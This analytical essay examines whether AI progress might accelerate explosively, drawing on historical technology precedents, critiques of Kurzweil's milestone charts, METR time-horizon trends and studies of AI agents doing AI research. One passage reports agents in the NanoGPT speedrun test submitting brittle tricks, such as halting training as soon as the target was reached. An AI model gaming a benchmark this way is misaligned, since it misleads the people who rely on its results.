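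Developing countries that have adopted a technology use it about 53 per cent as intensively as advanced economies do. Among technologies invented before 1990, this gap was wider for the newer ones, even though countries adopted those after a shorter wait.

### AI's spread so far

AI has spread very quickly when measured by first use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, less than three years after its release. Like 4G, ChatGPT relied mostly on what people already had, since anyone with a phone and an internet connection could try it.

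Businesses have been slower to adopt AI. The share of American firms that report using it rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). If it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50 per cent in a little under five years. Electric motors took about twenty years to go from supplying 5 per cent of factories' driving power to supplying 50 per cent. But a firm can answer yes to the Census question if it uses AI for only a small part of its work, so the two figures measure different stages of adoption.

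Profits are closer to what the electricity figures measured. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Similarly, in programming, AI has increased the amount of code people write more than it has increased the number of products they finish.

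These figures are what we would expect if companies were using AI the way factories first used electric motors, by attaching them to their old shafts. An account of AI's spread published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, separates diffusion, in which early users learn what the systems are good for and how to avoid their risks, from adaptation, in which whole industries and some laws change. It describes adaptation as the slowest stage, with electrification as its example. But the McKinsey figures would look much the same if AI were not useful enough to raise profits in most companies, or if competition forced companies to pass the savings on to customers. Comparing companies that have reorganised their work around AI with companies that have only bought it would give better evidence than either survey.

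### Why earlier feedback did not run away

Earlier general-purpose technologies also helped to improve themselves. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, which made more coal available to run steam engines, and steam railways carried the coal. Engineers later used computers to design computer chips. Neither kind of feedback led to runaway growth.

One reason is that each round of the feedback loop added little. Suppose that a 10 per cent fall in the cost of steam power makes coal 2 per cent cheaper, because engines drain the mines, and that coal accounts for half the cost of steam power. The cheaper coal then cuts the cost of power by another 1 per cent, which leads to a further cut of 0.1 per cent, and so on, for a total fall of only about 11 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a weak loop fits the prices Crafts collected. Running one horsepower of steam in a textile mill near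 Manchester cost £20.40 a year in 1800 and the same in 1830. Costs fell after that mainly because people had learned to build better boilers and had understood why high pressure worked, and steam engines could not help them work out the theory.

The main reply to those who use steam and electricity as precedents is that no earlier technology could itself invent. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison. When machines replaced muscle power, people could still earn a living through mental work, but it is unclear what they would do if machines took over that work too.

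In Jones's equation, a microscope or a computer raises δ, the productivity of each researcher, whereas an AI system that could do all of a researcher's work would add to L, the number of researchers. No past technology could add researchers who would then improve it further, so the fact that none set off runaway change is weak evidence about a technology that could.

The reply does not show that AI progress will accelerate beyond control. In the growth models, progress can slow down even with fully automated research if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. The difference between AI and earlier technologies is also partly one of degree for now. Computers already did some of the work of invention, such as simulating designs and checking them for errors, and AI systems still do only part of the work of research. As they take over more of it, steam and electricity become less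 useful as precedents.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position is mainly about how quickly AI will affect the economy. In slides for a talk with the same title, Narayanan says this will happen "Over decades." *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply published on Substack, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is logically correct, since something unprecedented can also start slowly. The Effective Altruism Forum post interprets Narayanan as expecting gradual progress over the next few decades towards systems that could replace people in much of their work. If that is what he expects, "normal" describes how fast AI will arrive but hardly describes the result, and he and his critics disagree less than their titles suggest.

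Slow adoption in the wider economy also need not slow AI research much. AI companies write their own tools, employ people who are keen to use them and can reorganise a team within weeks. Anthropic says Claude went from writing very little of the company's new code to writing most of it in about fifteen months, whereas the Census figure rose by four percentage points in eight months. A feedback loop could therefore become strong inside a few companies while most others were still working out how to use AI. The loop would still need chips, electricity and money from outside. If customers are slow to find profitable uses, revenue will grow more slowly, and the loop will depend even more on investors' patience.

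### Choosing a precedent

A forecast based on precedent depends on which precedent one picks and when one starts counting. The table shows when AI would have its largest measured effect if it took as long as each earlier technology did, counting from 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Precedent | From | To | Wait | Same wait after 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Watt's patent, 1769 | peak contribution to British growth, from 1850 | about 80 years | about 2100 |
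| Electricity | first central power stations, early 1880s | surge in factory productivity, from 1919 | about 40 years | about 2060 |
| Computers | first microprocessor, about 1970 | rise in American productivity growth, from 1996 | about 25 years | about 2050 |

The starting date matters as much as the choice of precedent. Counting from 1956, when AI became a named field of research, a wait as long as electricity's ended in 1996, and one as long as steam's will end in about 2036. None of the three precedents pushed an advanced economy's growth far above a few per cent a year, so anyone who chooses among them has already ruled out explosive growth.

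Farming is a precedent for a much larger change, since it sped up growth about 250-fold in Hanson's account. But farming took more than five thousand years to spread from the Middle East to Britain, and no one living through it would have noticed an acceleration. If AI is like farming, it could have enormous effects that arrive gradually.

A nuclear chain reaction fits the idea of an intelligence explosion better than steam, electricity or computers do. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each split causes less than one further split on average, the reaction dies out. If it causes more than one, the reaction grows, and in a bomb each generation of splits takes about a hundred-millionth of a second. Experience with uranium below this threshold would not suggest what happens above it. Similarly, in some models, growth accelerates once the product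 of several elasticities exceeds 1. But physicists had good reason to expect a chain reaction, because they had measured how many neutrons a splitting atom releases. Nobody has measured the corresponding numbers for AI nearly as precisely.

Nuclear energy also shows that a technology can spread slowly even when the process behind it is extremely fast. Physicists started the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, and nuclear bombs destroyed two cities less than three years later. More than eighty years later, nuclear power stations supply less than a tenth of the world's electricity, because they are expensive, take years to build and need public consent. To foresee both the bomb and the slow growth of nuclear power, a forecaster would have had to consider the obstacles to building power stations as well as the speed of the reaction.

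## How the choice of trend shapes the conclusion

A writer who extrapolates a trend has to choose what to plot, the start date and the scale. Each choice can make a steady record look explosive, or the reverse. *The Singularity Is Near* has been criticized for its choice of trends more than most books, because its second chapter is full of rising curves, from computer memory per dollar to scientific citations in nanotechnology. *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity Is Near*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Kurzweil seems to have cherry-picked these curves and that many technologies have broken his "law of accelerating returns".

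Thorstad cites a study in which the number of new drugs American regulators approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Someone who had seen only that trend would think technological progress was coming to a stop.

### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil's best-known chart, "Countdown to Singularity", plots milestones in the history of life and technology. According to *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, the notes on his website, one axis shows how many years ago each event happened and the other shows how many years passed before the next event. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points lie close to a straight line that falls towards the present, which makes it look as if the pace of change has been rising for billions of years.

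But anyone can produce such a line without knowing any history. Suppose a list contains six events, at these dates:

| Years before the present | Years until the next event |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 900 |
| 100 | 90 |
| 10 | – |

Each gap between events is nine-tenths of the earlier event's distance from the present, so the points form a straight line on logarithmic axes. If the pattern continued, further events would have happened one year ago, five weeks ago, four days ago and so on, with infinitely many before today. The trend therefore puts the singularity on the day someone drew up the list. Someone who spaced events the same way in 1800 would have found a singularity in that year.

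*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a post on a personal blog, proves that change appears to accelerate whenever events are evenly spaced on a timeline marked in powers of ten. Its author thinks people space events this way to cover a very long period while still including recent events that matter to readers. Someone in 1600 could have named as many great events from the previous century as people now name from the twentieth, but a modern list-maker would probably reduce them all to "the Reformation".

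In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber arranged past breakthroughs into a series that converges around 2040. But he also pointed out that a historian in 1525 could have used the same method on printing in the West (around 1444), Columbus's voyage (48 years later) and the Reformation (another 24 years later) to predict a convergence around 1540. In his 2007 paper *2006*, he suggested that people and history books may give equal space to ever longer stretches of the past, which would make important events always seem to be speeding up.

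Kurzweil's critic Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, was also one of his main sources. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Modis says that the data for the charts in Kurzweil's first chapter came from two of Modis's own articles, which used fourteen lists of milestones. The lists were not all independent, because one consisted of Modis's own guesses and he added the dates to another, which a Nobel laureate had supplied without them. A third came from a biology professor's class assignment that has since disappeared from the internet. Kurzweil then counted an average of thirteen of these lists as a fifteenth source.

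The combined list also groups events unevenly. It counts the invention of zero and decimals, the fall of Rome and the Muslim conquests as one milestone, even though they were centuries apart, while the twentieth century alone has three. Splitting that one milestone into separate events would add milestones to the Middle Ages and make the acceleration look weaker.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, defends the pattern. He converted Modis's gaps into a rate of milestones per year and found that it closely follows a simple hyperbola:

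Milestones per year = 2.054 ÷ (2029 − year)

Korotayev concludes that Kurzweil wrongly called the acceleration exponential and missed a mathematical singularity in his own data. Korotayev is right about the shape of the curve, but the invented list above also gives a hyperbola, 1.11 ÷ (years before the present), whose numerator depends only on how closely the list-maker spaces events. If every milestone is half as far from the end date as the one before, the numerator is exactly 2. The end date of 2029 is no more informative. Moving it from 2000 to 2029 hardly changes the position of any milestone before the Renaissance, so the date depends on the last handful of events.

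Korotayev's better argument is that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a similar series at about the same time from different sources, without knowing of Modis's. This makes it less likely that one person's choices produced the pattern, but it could still arise because both men, like most people, remember the recent past in more detail.

In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) accepts that fading memory alone could explain the crowding of milestones. He recalls someone telling him that he should have included Facebook among his milestones, and wonders whether anyone will know what it was in a thousand years. But he argues that the most important events of the last 700,000 years would keep their importance. This is plausible for fire or printing, but harder to believe of a list whose compiler has to decide whether radio, aeroplanes and modern physics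 are one milestone or three.

The chart also fails as a forecast. Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years before Kevin Drum (2005) discussed it in the Washington Monthly. Drum extended the line to his own time and found that major inventions should by then have been about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that no one can validly extend a line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, and that this chart merely showed that change had accelerated in the past. That is a fair answer to Drum, but a list of events with the right spacing would show past acceleration regardless of what had actually happened. The estimates of population and output discussed earlier are better evidence, because they measure a quantity instead of counting events that someone thought important.

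### Three doubling times from one chart

METR's data on AI avoid this problem because METR chooses the tasks before it tests a new system. It times skilled people on software tasks, runs AI systems on the same tasks, and estimates each system's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. A forecaster still has to decide where the trend begins. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported three doubling times for the horizons of the leading systems. The last column below applies each to a system with a horizon of 320 minutes, METR's figure at the time for Claude Opus 4.5.

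| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time until the horizon reaches a working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 2.7 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 1.8 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1.2 years |

All three figures predate a March 2026 correction that cut recent systems' horizons by up to 20 per cent. Applying it would lengthen the doubling times slightly.

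Researchers have good reasons for choosing different periods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the 131-day figure because it covers the years in which people have used leading AI systems for research. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits one line to all the data from February 2019 to November 2025, and finds a doubling time of 6.8 months for the tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. A longer period includes more systems, so one unusual system affects the trend less, but a shorter period is more relevant if companies have changed how they build AI.

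The falling doubling times are evidence that progress sped up. The 95 per cent ranges for the first two, 162 to 223 days and 107 to 161 days, do not overlap. If anything, comparing them understates the change, because the longer period includes the recent systems. But people may have chosen 2024 as a starting point after seeing the curve steepen, which would exaggerate the change. Individual systems can also affect the estimate a great deal. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates time horizons for AI systems that answer without first writing out their reasoning, found that leaving out GPT-3.5 made the doubling time substantially longer, but also much less certain.

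These three doubling times are not enough to establish whether growth is super-exponential. Suppose horizons doubled every seven months until the end of 2023 and every three months after that. Growth would have been exponential before and after the change, yet trends starting in 2019, 2023 and 2024 would have successively shorter doubling times. A feedback loop that kept getting stronger would produce the same pattern. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers need to know whether the doubling time has continued to fall since 2024.

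The data are weakest for the long tasks needed to answer that question. METR said in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours. Suppose a test includes ten tasks that take people longer than 16 hours, and a system can solve half of all such tasks. By chance, it could easily solve as few as two or as many as eight of the ten, which would make its estimated horizon far too short or far too long. If it solves all ten, the results put no upper limit on its horizon.

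Running the system on the same tasks again does little to narrow the error in its estimated time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. When a system attempted the same task repeatedly, its attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the attempts were independent. Further attempts therefore mostly repeat the first result. Narrowing the error much would require more long tasks, which are hard to make. METR's longest take people about 30 hours, and it already relies on an expert's estimate for 29 per cent of the human times because it could not get valid measurements.

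Equal percentage increases in the time horizon may not be equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that for tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long, length made little difference to how hard they were for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold rise. Nobody knows how much length will affect difficulty among tasks that take several weeks.

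Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they estimated each system's ability without converting it into human time, the results nearly matched METR's original chart after rescaling. This supports the overall trend, though they think METR may have been measuring ability instead of time horizons in the strict sense.

### One record on several scales

The shape of the trend would depend on the measure even if everyone agreed on the data and the period. Ord gives the example of chess, where a steady climb in rating means the odds of winning rise exponentially.

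In Ord's other example, steady progress becomes a singularity. Engineers can measure reliability by how often a system gets something right or by the mean time between failures. Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of error in each hour of work, and developers cut this by two percentage points a year.

| Year | Hours without an error | Average time between errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 hours |
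| 1 | 92% | 12.5 hours |
| 2 | 94% | about 17 hours |
| 3 | 96% | 25 hours |
| 4 | 98% | 50 hours |
| 5 | 100% | infinite |

The middle column plots as a straight line and the last as a hyperbola, though both describe the same machine. The machine stops making errors in year five, and nothing more dramatic happens then. Ord calls the hyperbola's infinity at that point a "coordinate singularity", a term from physics. The first mathematical description of a black hole had an infinity at its outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from their choice of coordinates.

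METR's time horizon resembles the time between failures. It could become infinite if an AI system did the kind of tasks it measures perfectly at any length, but that system might still be bad at learning from experience or having original ideas. Other systems might solve much harder problems with far less computing power. An infinite horizon would be a remarkable achievement, but not a singularity in any sense that Vinge or Kurzweil had in mind.

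The choice of measure affects whether growth is faster than exponential much more than it affects whether growth reaches infinity. Taking the logarithm of a quantity can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but if the quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. Ord shows that removing an infinity requires switching to a measure that has a ceiling, such as the percentage of correct answers.

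Whether AI progress as a whole appears to be accelerating depends on the period chosen. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. The pace has hardly changed since then. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen 14 points a year since September 2024. It went from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

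A chart that starts in 2023 therefore shows acceleration, and one that starts in late 2024 shows a straight line. This looks more like a single increase in the rate of progress than feedback that keeps getting stronger, although two years may be too short to see a gradual change. Progress along the straight line is still fast. By Cunningham and colleagues' earlier estimate, each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so 15 points a year has the same effect as making the software ten times as efficient every year.

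Kurzweil and Modis disagree about which trends to measure as well as what curves they follow. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis argued that several important trends were already slowing, including American economic output, Moore's law and the number of internet users. Kurzweil replied in the same volume that his law covers only the capacity and price-performance of information technology. He would measure the internet in bits instead of users, because the number of people doing anything is bound to level off. He accepted that each method of building computers follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. But he argued that calculations per second per dollar had kept rising for over a century as engineers moved from one method to the next.

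Kurzweil's definition is reasonable, and it answers the complaint about drugs. But it also makes his law much less general, because bits per dollar could keep rising fast while medicine, transport and output per person grew slowly. Modis believes that a chain of S-curves follows a larger S-curve, which also levels off. He may be right, but we cannot tell from this when the larger curve will level off, and Kurzweil estimated from physics that computing could still improve trillions of times over.

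### A wider sample of technologies

AI Impacts tried to avoid relying on a few favourite examples. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), it looked for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends, such as the size of ships, the length of bridges and the power of explosives. It measured each jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the previous rate. For instance, if the record for the longest bridge had been rising by 5 metres a year, a new bridge that beat it by 600 metres would be a jump of about 120 years. AI Impacts found ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once on at least one measure.

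Large jumps do happen, then, but most technological events are nothing like them. We can't infer much more about how common jumps are, because AI Impacts asked people for suspected examples and offered to pay for good ones, so its sample will contain a higher proportion of jumps than technology in general. The number of jumps found also depends on how many measures the researchers try for each invention.

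A jump is also different from lasting acceleration. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was so much bigger than other ships that nobody built a larger one for about forty years. A similar jump in AI would matter a great deal for safety, but it would not by itself make the next jump come sooner.

### What sceptics choose

Sceptics choose their examples too. In 2006, Modis argued that once an exponential curve begins to look explosive, it will grow less than a hundredfold more. He based this limit on world population, American oil production and the number of transistors on Intel's chips, all of which had begun to level off or seemed about to. He used his own judgement to pick the point where each curve starts to look explosive, although he acknowledged that nobody can define it rigorously. American oil output has since more than doubled from its low in 2008, because companies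 learned to extract oil from shale.

Modis deserves credit for making testable forecasts. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update written twenty years after his original forecast, he noted that an exponential trend would have brought new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, while his S-curve put the next one around 2033. He had seen no new milestones. In 2025, he decided that AI had become a milestone in 2023, ten years earlier than his curve had predicted. He refitted the curve, moved the next milestone to 2050–2052 and concluded once more that the pace of change was at its peak. But by his dating, the internet came 45 years after the previous milestone and AI came 28 years after the internet, so someone else could take the same dates as a sign that change was still accelerating.

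Another way of selecting evidence is to list things that AI can't do and treat them as lasting limits. Such lists have gone out of date quickly. The best AI system solved about 5 per cent of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, when Epoch launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the set saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best systems. Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score was about 0.5 per cent in March 2026, 30 per cent in July and 63 per cent in early September.

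Rapid rises in AI benchmark scores are weaker evidence for an explosion than they seem. Benchmark designers choose tasks that current AI systems fail, so scores start low and have little room to fall. Percentages also make steady progress look sudden. If a system's odds of solving a typical problem rise tenfold every three months, its score might go from 1 per cent to 9, 50, 91 and 99. The score leaps from 9 to 91 per cent in six months, but the odds grow at the same rate throughout. Benchmarks on which AI makes little progress also get less attention, so people tend to remember the ones on which it improved quickly.

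### Rules for a fairer sample

A fair comparison needs a rule for choosing trends that does not depend on how they turned out. For example, a researcher could follow every measure that an industry published regularly in a given year, including those that later stalled or that people stopped updating. For historical milestones, the best safeguard is to use lists made in the past. If encyclopedias printed in 1800 and 1900 also show events crowding towards their own publication dates, the crowding comes from the people who make the lists.

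Researchers should also show how the result changes with the starting date, as METR did, and test whether a single change of pace fits the data as well as continuous acceleration does. They should report at least two measures of the same progress. If one can grow without limit, the other should have a ceiling. Above all, they should not count related measures as separate confirmations. METR's time horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index and most benchmark scores come from the same few companies' models, so a single improvement in their training methods would raise all of them.

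Forecasters on either side should say in advance what would prove them wrong. For AI, someone who expects self-sustaining acceleration could predict that the Epoch Capabilities Index will rise by clearly more than 16 points over the next year, and someone who expects a plateau could predict a rise of clearly less than 14. Both would need to allow for changes in spending on chips.

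## What has been measured in AI research

A chart of AI capability cannot show why capability is rising. More chips, more researchers or a lucky idea would produce much the same chart as AI that speeds up a company's research. Telling these causes apart requires measuring how AI affects the research itself. The most reliable method is an experiment that randomly assigns when people may use AI. Few such experiments exist, and most published figures come from the companies that make the systems.

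### Trials with programmers

METR ran the best-known experiment between February and June 2025. Experienced programmers listed tasks they planned to do on open-source projects, and METR randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). Yet the programmers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, and the trial became a standard reason to distrust people's estimates of their own productivity.

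Those programmers used early-2025 tools, which newer systems have long since surpassed. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the same programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI, and the new ones 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

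METR does not trust these figures much, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of the programmers, 30 to 50 per cent said they held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided problems that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

This kind of selection can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI shortens eight of them to nine hours and the other two to one hour. AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26 per cent. If the programmer leaves the two tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10 per cent.

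METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low and that AI was helping programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, but it cannot say how much more. The problem will get worse as AI improves, since the people who gain most from AI are the least willing to give it up for a study. Neither trial was about AI research. Writing software is a large part of that work, but researchers also choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results.

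### Agents against a well-optimised record

The NanoGPT speedrun is closer to AI research. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight graphics chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two, a 33-fold speed-up. METR (2026) found that techniques taken directly from elsewhere had multiplied the speed by 6.7, adapted techniques by a further 3, and new inventions by a further 1.6. AI agents shared the credit for four of the later records, but METR called their contributions "relatively shallow".

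In July, METR (2026) tested how much agents could add on their own. It started six models from the 78th record, by which point people had already found the easy improvements, and let each spend up to $10,000 on computing over five days. METR also estimated what the same progress would cost if people did the work. From interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record, it concluded that people needed about 16 hours for each 1 per cent improvement, which would cost roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

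The two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The apparent gains came from random variation in training times. Claude Opus 4.8 made the largest gain, about 1.5 per cent, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent. At METR's price, $10,000 of human work would have produced a gain of about 4 per cent.

The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's small gain and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the other changes were brittle tricks, such as stopping the training as soon as the model reached the target. The maintainer described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs", but he called GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data a good idea of the kind people often contribute.

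METR defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which people become better value than the agent. It was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, so both were worth using for small budgets. These figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. The horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120 if people could improve the record by 1 per cent for $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost them $10,000.

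METR compares the agents to apple pickers who can reach only the lower branches. They pick those apples quickly and cheaply, but sending them back to the same tree adds little, which would explain why running an agent twice does not double its gains. For the same reason, cheaper computing may not change the result from one set-up much. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a better set-up would have wasted less but doubts that the agents would have found a much larger speed-up.

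The study's estimates of human effort also matter for the growth models. Each 1 per cent improvement seemed to take people about the same amount of work whether training took three minutes or a minute and a half. In Jones's equation, that puts β close to zero, meaning that ideas were hardly getting harder to find. If the same were true of AI research in general, the feedback from AI to better AI would be much stronger than most estimates suggest. But METR doubts that the effort would stay constant over a wider range, and its evidence on how long people worked is thin. For one record, the contestant reported 40 hours of work, while the AI model's estimate was about seven.

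Newer models do much better. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, by the AI company Prime Intellect, tested 18 models in a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. The starting point was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 3,018, closing 39 per cent of the gap, and Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82 per cent. The agents had no internet access, so they could not look up the winning entries.

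This was an easier test than METR's, because the agents started far behind the record and could rediscover improvements that people had already made. They may also have learned some of those improvements in training. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of its 153 runs, and everything that worked resembled published techniques. Still, Fable 5 saved twice as many steps as Opus 4.8, so METR's small gains from July are already a poor guide to what the best agents can do.

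Both studies also leave out the way most researchers use AI. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR measured AI working alone, although people and AI usually work together. Together they might achieve far more than either would alone, or less than people working alone, as happened in METR's early 2025 trial.

### Research without a stopwatch

Agents in the speedrun can test every idea by timing it. Much research has no such test, because part of the work is deciding what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether experts would accept agents' work on this kind of research. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6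 Sol on one of the papers turned out much the same. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the original authors may have been especially hard to please about their own questions.

Anthropic reports a much more successful project, in which a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of its full ability that the strong model showed under the weak model's supervision. Two researchers had reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells.

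The difference between these outcomes fits what METR saw elsewhere. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that when progress is easy to check, agents at AI companies complete projects that would take human experts days or weeks. An agent with a clear score can try hundreds of ideas and keep what works, but without one it needs something like a researcher's judgement.

Anthropic has tried to measure that judgement using 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had made a poor choice. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. A Claude model that could see how the session had ended then compared each answer with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments at which the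 researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent. The first result suggests that models are getting better at avoiding mistakes people make. It does not show that they choose better than researchers overall, and a Claude model judged both tests.

### How the companies define their figures

AI companies have published several measures of how much AI contributes to their research. Every figure in this table except the last comes from Anthropic.

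| Measure | What it counts | Who rated it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude | Share of lines in the company's production code | Anthropic's attribution software | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Code per engineer | Lines added to that code per engineer per day | Anthropic's own count | 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
| Training-code task | How much faster Claude makes code that trains a small model | Timing, plus fixed correctness checks | About 3 times in May 2025, about 52 times in April 2026 |
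| Productivity poll | Output with Claude compared with output without any AI | 130 research staff | Median of about 4 times in March 2026 |
| R&D Automation Index | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Claude | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| "Automated research intern" | Whether AI can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction | OpenAI | OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached this |

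The training-code task has the firmest measurement, because it is scored by timing the code. The 52-fold speed-up on this task is far larger than the 1.5 per cent that Opus 4.8 gained in the NanoGPT contest, mainly because the starting code left more room for improvement. Anthropic gives its models code that nobody has worked hard to optimise, and a skilled person could make it four times as fast in four to eight hours. The NanoGPT code had already been through 77 rounds of improvement. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a real-world training speed-up. The rise from 3-fold to 52-fold within a year does show that its models got much better at this type of task, but the same skill will bring much smaller gains at a company whose own code is already efficient.

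The R&D Automation Index covers a broader range of work and relies more on judgement. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that goes from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (AI working with no person involved). In *AI is now building AI*, Raj explains that Claude "collaborates" at level 3, doing large pieces of the work under close direction, and "leads" at level 4, completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. In August, more than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

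According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorting them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model gave the rating. Anthropic therefore used its own product to measure how useful that product was. The ratings may be fair, but outsiders can't know without seeing how people rate a sample of the same tasks.

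The choice of tasks also affects how large AI's share of the work appears. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, a first attempt at a standard list, divides the work into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and invites readers to report missing tasks. A list that splits coding into many tasks but counts "choose a research direction" as one could make AI's share look large. A list based on the work of July 2026 will also include projects that staff took on only because Claude had reduced the effort they required.

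The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, but Claude's contribution may have grown by less than 26-fold. In February, a task counted as level 3 if Claude could do most of it but needed frequent direction. A modest improvement could then have moved many such tasks to level 4 at about the same time. If the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with much of the remaining work, so the true figure could be higher, but the index cannot show how much higher.

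OpenAI itself defined the "research intern" milestone. Its announcement, *Research acceleration*, says that people still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Agents that need this much help can still save researchers a good deal of time, but the amount depends on how long each intervention takes, which a count of successful tasks does not include.

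### More code than finished work

Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much code as in 2024, but the company says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Engineers write more code when it takes less effort, including code for tools they would previously have done without. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes for one class of software error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Presumably nobody would have done this work without Claude, so counting the four years as time saved would exaggerate the benefit.

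Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the eightfold rise implies under every standard economic model that coding agents have at least doubled researchers' output at Anthropic. Others at METR disagree, and Kwa says that Claude had checked his mathematics but no other person had.

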